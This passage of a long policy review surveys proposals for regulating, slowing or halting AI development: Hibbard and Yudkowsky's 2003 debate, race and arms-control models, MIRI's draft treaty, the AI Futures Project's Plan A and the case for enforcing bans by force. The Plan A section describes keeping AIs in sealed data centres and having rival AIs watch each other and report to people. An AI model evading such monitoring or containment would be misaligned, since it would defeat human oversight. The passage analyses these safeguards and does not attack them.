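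In a reply to Hibbard on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves. He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people produce an AI by brute force.

Yudkowsky also listed what he took to be Hibbard's assumptions. The first were that AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals, that everyone has much the same technology, and that progress is gradual, with no single AI taking off ahead of the others. The rest were that giving an AI a morality is easy, that officials can inspect a design and see whether it is safe, and that voters can sensibly dispute the remaining choices. Yudkowsky rejected all of these assumptions, but conceded that he might treat the matter as ordinary politics if AIs were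 programs with large social effects that could not rapidly improve themselves.

Hibbard denied holding several of these views, including that safe AI would be easy. But he did think that officials could judge AI designs, as they already did for nuclear power stations, and that nobody could keep important algorithms from powerful organisations for long. He admitted that regulation might fail, but wrote that "unsafe AI is a sure thing" without a broad political movement behind regulation.

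Goertzel, who was also on the list, thought their main disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Hibbard accepted on 26 May that regulation would be useless if a superintelligence arrived before the public could react. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, because a machine would need much experience to use its intelligence well. He therefore thought regulation could wait until machines began to surprise people, and that before then it would only hinder research.

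In the same message he answered the objection that regulation would slow down honest projects and let outlaws win. He argued that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections. A government project could also outspend them many times over, since the American defence budget was then about $400 billion a year. Designers would have to prove their designs safe, so inspectors would not need to understand every design unaided. Requiring proof answers the complaint that officials are too stupid, but not Yudkowsky's point about enforcement, since in 2003 nobody knew what such a proof would look like.

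Yudkowsky's point about enforcement applies to rules about how to make an AI safe, but much less to a rule that forbids the largest machines, because an inspector would only have to find and count computers. The parts of Hibbard's draft on chips and server centres needed no theory of Friendliness, and they have aged much better than the part about happiness.

### Whether the public should decide

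Hibbard's case for regulation did not depend entirely on whether his scheme would work. He expected some wealthy and powerful institution to create the first superintelligence and give it the institution's own values, such as profit or military power. He thought the only safe institution was a democratic government under pressure from an aggressive public movement, like the consumer and environmental movements. He also thought that people resist changes others force on them, so anyone who respected humanity enough to want a good future for it should also ask for people's consent.

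Yudkowsky answered that democracy has no divine right and "does not confer infallibility." He wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

Three years later, in a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute planned to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who would enforce its design without government. The Sysop was one answer to the enforcement question, but it gave the public as little say as Hibbard feared. Yudkowsky's argument that legislators do not know how little they know also applies to private teams.

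Some later proposals were milder. According to the Alignment Forum's *Regulation and AI risk*, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested in 2012 that boards like those that approve university experiments on people should review research that might lead to AGI. The legal scholar John McGinnis had argued in 2010 that government should fund research rather than regulate it, partly because regulation would have to be global to succeed.

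### AI control and nuclear arms control

Hibbard had called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing and that democracies, being richer, would build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, took up the international problem more systematically in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009). People who expected an intelligence explosion often dismissed regulation, arguing that countries compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

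In a 2011 abstract on the same subject, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control.

They gave two reasons for the larger gain. First, an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a decisive one. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and gaps of several years did not let the leader disarm the others. If AIs were compressing decades of weapons research into months, a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind. Second, developing the AI could itself cause a catastrophe, even if nobody used it as a weapon. Deterrence and alliances give the neighbours of a new nuclear power some protection, but they would give none against an AI accident that killed everyone.

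The Manhattan Project gives little guidance on how leaders would behave in such a case, because none of them had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of human extinction to get the bomb. Its scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. The more formal analysis came after the tests. In an AI race, the winner would collect most of the benefits while everyone shared the risk, so Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless competitors to pull ahead.

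Verification would also be harder than for nuclear weapons, which take rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment to make. AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so checking an agreement would mean monitoring scientists and computers throughout every member country. AI also has enormous civilian value, so they thought governments would need strong evidence of a near-term danger before banning it.

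Punishment after the fact might not work at all. If a state secretly builds a nuclear bomb, other states can still impose sanctions when they find out, but a state that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion may be too powerful to punish by then. Suppose that a state gains *G* by cheating and loses *P* if it is caught, which happens with probability *q*. The penalty deters a state that cares only about these amounts if *qP* is greater than *G*. For nuclear weapons, *q* includes the chance of discovery years later, but for AI it includes only the chance of discovery in time to stop the project. Deterrence therefore requires a higher chance of early detection as *G* becomes very large.

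Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might solve the problem they had described. If such systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and could then develop AI more slowly. This is much like the plan for a safe AI that stops the others, but with governments in charge of it.

Their comparison with nuclear materials is weaker than it was in 2011, because the most capable AI systems now need large numbers of specialised chips. Their argument about punishment is still sound, since it does not depend on a project's size.

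### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple game to study how competition affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

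A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, while if *e* is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

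If two teams have *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.6 and 1.3, the outcome depends on what they know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster would cancel the benefit. The more capable team wins, and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2. A weak team takes more risk because it needs the advantage this gives. The stronger team chooses *s* = 0.8, wins, and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

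If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one knows it is only 0.3 behind. At this level of enmity, it would accept any risk for a chance to win. The leader can be sure of winning only if its rival could not overtake it even by taking no precautions, so the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3, which makes the risk of disaster 70 per cent.

Knowledge can also help. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the leader would be 1.2 ahead and could afford full safety. But two random draws between 0 and 2 are less than 1 apart three-quarters of the time. Averaged over all possible draws, the risk is zero when nobody knows anything, 1/3 when each team knows its own capability, and 5/12 when everyone knows everything. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks for several cases:

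| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and the race is safer when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

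The result about information is a problem for regulators, because inspections reveal how far each project has got. If an inspectorate publishes what it finds but cannot enforce safety, it may push two close rivals into taking more risks. Armstrong and colleagues noted, however, that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, and that full information can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. They recommended building trust, merging teams, and making agreements that move everyone away from the equilibrium. An enforced minimum level of safety would do this directly.

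The model assumes that every team has the same level of enmity, chooses its safety level only once, and judges the risk correctly. Real teams disagree about the danger, and an overconfident team might cut corners even where the model predicts full safety. The case without information is also less relevant now than it was in 2013, when people had little idea how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies that publish test scores for each new AI system are closer to the case where everyone knows everything.

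### Chip factories and cooperation between states

Hibbard had pointed out in passing that few companies can make chips. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed the point in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). Moore's law is the trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. By Branwen's count, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. About 20 could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and a later update to the essay gave a figure of $26 billion for one planned for 2015. Branwen concluded that global regulation of these factories could slow progress in computing.

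Branwen argued that even if regulation drove production into many small, hidden factories, it would still slow progress, as the regulator wanted. Manufacturers build huge factories because small ones cannot compete on cost, so scattered production would make chips more expensive. Sixty years of steady progress did not prove that nobody could slow it, since governments had subsidised the industry throughout.

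Branwen did not argue that anyone should do this, and warned that slower economic growth leads to deaths in poor countries. The essay was mainly about delaying brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which would need enormous computing power. Branwen thought a cleverly designed AI might need far less, so restricting chips could make such an AI more likely to come first. Today's leading AI systems take enormous computing power to train, so chip factories are a better place to control AI than Branwen expected.

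Any such control would need the cooperation of rival governments. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, a researcher who wrote about reducing suffering, expected states eventually to take over AI development or work closely with the companies doing it. He recommended better verification, stronger treaties and international institutions, and less nationalism. He wrote that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, which corresponds to *e* = 0 in the race model.

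Tomasik also reported evidence against his own hopes. The arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood had found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to pursue at the time. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American military might try to prevent advanced AI, most thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. In support of his hopes, Tomasik cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

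A friend warned Tomasik that talking about an AI arms race might start one, but he thought the risk was small. He argued that governments would be more willing to negotiate if they considered the problem decades ahead, because most AI research was still public and a country would lose little by waiting for the talks to succeed.

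## Halt or slow development by treaty

Tomasik urged governments to negotiate early, but by 2025 the leading companies were keeping their best methods secret and the United States was restricting exports of AI chips to China. Two groups have since written detailed proposals for what governments could still agree to. Researchers at MIRI want to halt the development of more capable AI until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, wants to slow development so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040.

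### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a treaty because they think no country can stop AI alone. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Under the treaty, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition that almost every other state joins.

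An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could make recommendations but not vote. This arrangement matches the present distribution of power in AI, and two governments can act faster than a larger group. But other governments would have to follow rules for a major industry set by Washington and Beijing. The researchers hope to persuade them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction those that refuse.

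The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training an AI, so the working rules are about compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over the code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine.

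The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of the training run in the earlier example. Companies had already released models trained with more than that, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but would ban training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. They admit that nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and they set the limit low because setting it too high could be fatal.

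### Why the chip limit is so low

Because the MIRI researchers limit a training run's total FLOP, rather than a machine's speed as Hibbard did, they have to stop people from reaching that total in secret. Their draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If developers get 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, as in the earlier example, the times are roughly as follows:

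| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 300 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 48 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 18 days |

A limit of 1,000 chips would be nearly useless, because the owner could break the ban in a month. With 16 chips, the owner would need years. Scher and colleagues estimated that the owner would still need two years even with faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips. They did not propose a lower limit because small clusters are hard to find and they wanted to leave hobbyists alone, though they say the limit might have to fall to eight.

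Someone could try to evade the limit by spreading chips over many small sites and training one model on all of them. The draft forbids both this kind of training and research on how to improve it, and it treats chips with fast connections between them as a single cluster. An inspector who cannot see the small sites would have to learn of them from sales records or an informer.

Each member would have 120 days to register its larger chip clusters and move them to declared sites. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing AIs on them. Inspectors would at first have to work on site, because the security features in current chips are too weak for remote monitoring. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would let owners run models but not train them. If inspectors could not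 tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

These checks cover training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing AIs could do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is less safe now. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, complained that AI companies were automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If an existing AI can do useful AI research, inspectors also have to know what it is working on, which is harder to check than training and far more intrusive.

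A member that suspected another of hiding a project could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the researchers took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule would suit this agreement better, because its two leading members are also the most likely to be able to hide a large project.

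### Limits on research

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They propose that treaty members ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

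Some proponents of a treaty restricting AI research think states could enforce it because few people do the work. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Officials would interview former researchers, track where they now work, and place auditors in some organisations. Informers and their families could get asylum. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

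The draft's restrictions on research would be the hardest part for a free society to accept. The researchers point to an American law of 1946 under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. It is still unclear whether the constitution allows this, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have let the Supreme Court decide. AI methods are also in textbooks and on millions of people's computers, which was never true of bomb designs. The researchers agree that banning research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that if a treaty limited only compute, better algorithms could still lead to superintelligence, and that each year of better algorithms would force inspectors to look for smaller clusters, until they had to inspect home computers.

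### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement, so they sketch a path to it. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Their officials would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. The two countries would then test ways of monitoring chips and negotiate the limits before the full agreement took effect.

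This is how arms control has usually developed, but it fits badly with the researchers' warning against waiting. They say chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and stopping will get much harder once someone has trained a dangerous AI. Every year of confidence-building makes each of these more likely. A crisis might let governments skip the early stages, and having a draft treaty ready would then be useful.

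The agreement has no end date. The researchers suggest that governments lift the halt when the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AIs pursue the goals people intend, has solved problems reliably for years and its experts agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. Lifting the halt would also require strong controls against misuse and a single cautious project, under global monitoring, to build the superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the council acts by consensus, any one government could keep the halt in place by saying that the experts did not agree enough.

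A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that requires as much of a country that leaves. They added the rule because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

They accept that all this monitoring could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave the most powerful technology ever made under the control of between one and ten people. They also doubt proposals for a short pause in which AIs do the alignment research, because early AIs may not be good enough at it, and AIs that are good enough may not be safe to rely on. The AI Futures Project bases its own plan on the hope that AIs can do this research during such a pause.

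### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A because the group recommends it rather than predicts it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. When the plan was released in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers do not believe people can hold off superintelligence for good, only delay it until the world is ready.

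Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace nearly all the existing ones, and move both into licensed data centres where each side can audit the other. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Each country would still regulate its own companies, which could keep training and selling AIs up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

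In the story, AIs are about as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and the two countries stop making them more capable. They keep these AIs in sealed data centres with connections too slow to copy an AI out quickly. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Billions of expert-level AIs then work on alignment, and if they have not solved it after a decade, the pause can continue. Once the researchers are very sure of success, around 2040, governments give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people go on deciding ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows.

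Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to buy time by forbidding an intelligence explosion. The second is to publish what happens in the data centres that do AI research, including the training methods, while keeping customers' conversations private. The third is to let many companies and countries reach the same level, so that no one has a monopoly. The fourth is to make the growth of compute reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, each side could disable the data centres the other had built since signing it.

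There are two proposals for enforcing a treaty, and Kokotajlo would use both. Under the first, new chips would stop working unless the rival country regularly supplied a code. Under the second, the United States would build its new data centres in a country near China, such as Mongolia, while China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each side could then disable the other's new computers without attacking its home territory.

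Under this slowdown, the economy would still double in size every year or so, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. The rest would live on a dividend from the AI economy. MIRI's draft would leave people with roughly the AI they have now, so the public would have to accept very different things under the two plans.

### How long a deal can last

The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development. In the most thorough version, they also dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, so a country that broke the agreement would have to rebuild the industry before it could build an AI. Scher and colleagues considered this for MIRI's draft but kept the chips, because they think inspectors can monitor them and because existing AI is useful.

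Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he does not expect a shutdown to last. Alexander cites the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Russia suspended its part in the last START treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The project also estimates that a hidden effort could build something dangerous in somewhat over a decade, and better chips and algorithms would eventually make inspection hopeless. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

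The strength of this argument depends on how often such agreements fail. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 28 per cent chance of lasting twenty-five and an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, it still has a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. MIRI's researchers can point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. However, four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, and a single exception would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

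Hidden projects pose another problem for a shutdown. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be small compared with the hundreds of millions in Plan A's open projects, but in a world that had given up AI chips, it might be the most powerful AI project. Kokotajlo therefore likes being able to adjust the speed of the open projects so that they stay ahead of hidden ones.

Supporters of a long halt reply that Plan A leaves too little time for a problem of unknown difficulty. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to do. One of the plan's authors answered that raising the whole population's intelligence within thirty years was almost impossible, and that smarter people might race faster. The same author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan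 A." Kokotajlo has said he might switch to it if it proved more feasible and more stable.

### Open or restricted research

MIRI's researchers want to stop better training methods from spreading, while Kokotajlo's group wants to publish them. Kokotajlo argues that open research lets outside scientists find dangerous practices and lets a rival company argue against a project in front of its regulator. An auditor who visits monthly can miss what happens between visits or fail to understand it. If the records are public as the work goes on, thousands of experts can see a violation at once.

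Another commenter on the announcement objected that researchers have made most of their progress by sharing ideas openly. Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. A later paper might describe a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and then controlling data centres would not help. The commenter wanted to require security clearances for researchers and to station American officials in Chinese laboratories and Chinese officials in American ones.

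A third participant pointed out a weakness in that proposal. If both governments learned of such a method and the public did not, each could use it in secret. The deal would then depend on both governments being too afraid of the technology to use it. The commenter replied that secrecy would at least delay the discovery, and that even a discovery known only to the two governments would probably lead to extinction within a few years.

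Plan A tries to hold back new algorithms and have its companies advance mainly by using more chips, so this objection applies to it less than its openness suggests. But Plan A relies on there being few breakthroughs that are easy to find, while MIRI's researchers are trying to prevent people from looking for them. If such a breakthrough is likely, Plan A would spread it fastest.

### Whether compute should grow

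Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, criticised Plan A for piling up "dry tinder." Under the deal, companies would build enormous numbers of chips that they may not use to speed up AI research. If the deal failed, they could redirect the chips to that research within days. Kokotajlo accepts the danger and estimates that a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month from it in 2033. Davidson would instead restrict the number of chips and let algorithms improve. If that deal failed, companies would still need years to build the missing data centres.

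Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for the original version. Unlike a data centre, an algorithm can't be destroyed once it exists. Safety methods that worked for older kinds of AI may also fail on new ones, whereas more copies of a familiar AI add only a little risk. Finally, the only trustworthy design may need far more compute than its rivals, perhaps ten times as much, which a world with plenty of chips can supply.

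These are good reasons only if someone disables the chips when the deal fails. If nobody does, Davidson's version is clearly safer. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes that limiting compute would also be easier to enforce, and encourages others to write that scenario. One reader who favours limiting compute guessed that heavy limits on its supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years.

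### Would the two governments agree?

Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo adds that even if it does, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. Together these figures give a chance of between 4 and 17 per cent that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives but still thinks the alternatives are worse.

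*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic's essay on LessWrong, notes that the plan explains how governments would see each other's research and destroy each other's computers, but has no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches the second step. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic thinks that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on such terms, and that nothing about this kind of bargaining makes a wise outcome likely. One of the plan's authors replied that even a deal with so little structure would improve on the present, and invited readers to suggest something better. MIRI's text does have a procedure,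 with deadlines of 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. But it ends in a council where each side has a veto, so the two presidents might still have to settle the dispute themselves.

The critic also doubted that China would want the deal. The scenario assumes that China expects to lose the race, but the critic put the American lead at perhaps eight months and listed industries in which China is ahead, such as batteries and industrial robots. The author conceded that a confident China would be less interested, though the United States would then have more reason to make an offer. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, argues instead that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips, and gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

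That is a good argument against a slowdown based on trust, but a weaker one against a deal in which each side inspects the other. NIPP also objects that governments cannot count and cap AI like missiles, because AI is a general-purpose technology. It thinks the important competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent, but MIRI's researchers propose to count those same inputs. The objection does show why limiting AI would cost so much more than limiting missiles, which costs the rest of the economy almost nothing.

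Both plans would need the consent of others besides the two presidents. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that courts would hear the owners' claims. He adds that the scenario overlooks how AI could strengthen the Communist Party's power within China. Kokotajlo now partly agrees with such criticism. He would have the United States regulate its companies first, perhaps by making them use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks this might slow progress by a quarter or a half, and would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones.

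Another objection to Plan A is that it could enable surveillance. Plan A expects almost all work to pass through AI, and it would give governments physical access to the machines that run it. It promises that some of these machines will keep no record of what customers ask, but the critic on LessWrong calculated that the firmest guarantee covers 100,000 H100-equivalents, while as many as 100 billion have no guarantee, a ratio of one to a million. The author replied that the plan would still work with much more privacy, and that people would have less protection in a world where a few companies held all the power. A commenter then asked why two governments able to agree on Plan A would not agree on a version without the privacy protections. Plan A's best answer is that the public would be able to see more of what was happening, but this helps only where the public can also remove its government.

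### Enforcement and the risk of war

In March 2023 Yudkowsky responded in TIME to an open letter calling for AI companies to pause for six months, which he thought was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and for a limit on compute that would fall as algorithms improved. Governments would enforce the ban under an international agreement. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. He later explained that he had mentioned force openly because all politics rests on force and vague language hides what a policy would involve.

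Scher and colleagues put a more cautious version into legal language. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If there was credible evidence that someone was building a superintelligence or preparing to, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against AI hardware. The action would have to be proportionate and stop when the threat ended, and could not be used as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The acting country would have to explain its actions publicly, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Older treaties left this kind of enforcement unstated, but the researchers spell it out because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter and clear limits make abuse harder.

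The limits are weaker than they look. The council reviews an attack only after it happens, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Countries that never joined have not promised to refrain from retaliation. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter's wording refers to an armed attack, which a training run is not. As precedents, the researchers cite actions against Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Any country would be more reluctant to use force against a nuclear power, so between the United States and China the agreement would last only as long as both preferred it to a race.

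Whether an attack on a project is worth the risk of war depends heavily on how dangerous the project is and how good the evidence is. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, an attack certain to stop the project would reduce the expected harm only if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the intelligence about the project was as likely to be wrong as right, that limit would fall to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky regards extinction as the almost certain result of building a superintelligence with current methods, so his estimate would justify nearly any risk of war. Someone who thinks the danger is 1 per cent would rarely approve an attack. Governments with such different estimates could sign the same treaty and discover their disagreement only in a crisis.

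Plan A aims to lower the risk of war by arranging in advance for rivals to be able to disable each other's computers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this could still lead to a world war, but that war would be less likely than if a country had to fire missiles at data centres near its rival's cities. A country that used this power would suffer badly, since the other side would surely respond in kind. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be that severe so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute.

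Davidson argues that a country under nuclear attack has little reason to hold back, but a country that disables its rival's computers will lose its own, and by the 2030s that could ruin its economy. A government planning to break the deal might therefore bet that nobody would dare to respond. The LessWrong critic adds that radar can show when missiles are in the air, whereas a panel of experts who often disagree would have to judge whether an AI project is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even disable everyone's computers to gain an advantage.

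Kokotajlo admits the bluff might work. He imagines a future American president who believes the companies have solved alignment and lets them go ahead, while other governments are worried but not worried enough to wreck the world economy. The United States would build a superintelligence, and everyone else could only hope its safety case was right. He still prefers this to the present course, because scientists in many countries would have had several years to look for mistakes in the safety case.

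## Let states stop each other's projects by force or threat

Scher and colleagues would permit force only to uphold a treaty, and only after diplomacy had failed. Some writers have asked what a government should do, or would do regardless of advice, if it discovered that a rival was close to superintelligence and there was no treaty.

### Bostrom's last resort

*Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom's survey of the ways humanity might die out or permanently ruin its future, recommends keeping "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action." Bostrom reasoned that countries cannot remove such risks separately, because a ban in most of them achieves little if a few go ahead. Agreement among all states is slow and often impossible. Some holdouts may demand so much for their signatures that the bargaining fails, even when a deal would benefit everyone. A powerful state or a coalition might therefore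 have to act without general consent and before anyone has been attacked.

Bostrom's worked example was nanotechnology, not AI. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a machine that could assemble objects atom by atom, and that other laboratories were not far behind. In this scenario, tiny self-copying machines that could destroy the biosphere would clearly be much easier to build than a defence against them. Bostrom wanted countries to accept temporary limits on the technology, with thorough monitoring, and to put pressure on any that refused. If persuasion failed, they would have to use or threaten force.

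He argued that the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the usual moral rule against violating such a country's sovereignty. He considered the decision to develop such a technology without adequate regulation an act of aggression, since it put other countries in more danger than firing a few nuclear missiles at random would. He thought the intervention should be no greater than the threat required, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom had no say in their leaders' decision. He wanted people to discuss this early because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger for themselves, and this one might destroy humankind the first time it appeared.

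The argument is persuasive for Bostrom's example, but it depends largely on his stipulation that inaction would very probably end in catastrophe. Governments have no comparable knowledge about any AI project, and experts disagree widely about the danger. Bostrom also did not apply the argument to AI. In the next part of the paper he recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help with other risks. He didn't settle who decides that the emergency is real, and a government that would benefit from crippling its rival is a poor judge of that.

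### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 three Americans published a case that relies less on moral judgement: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that powerful states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, whether or not anyone approves. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

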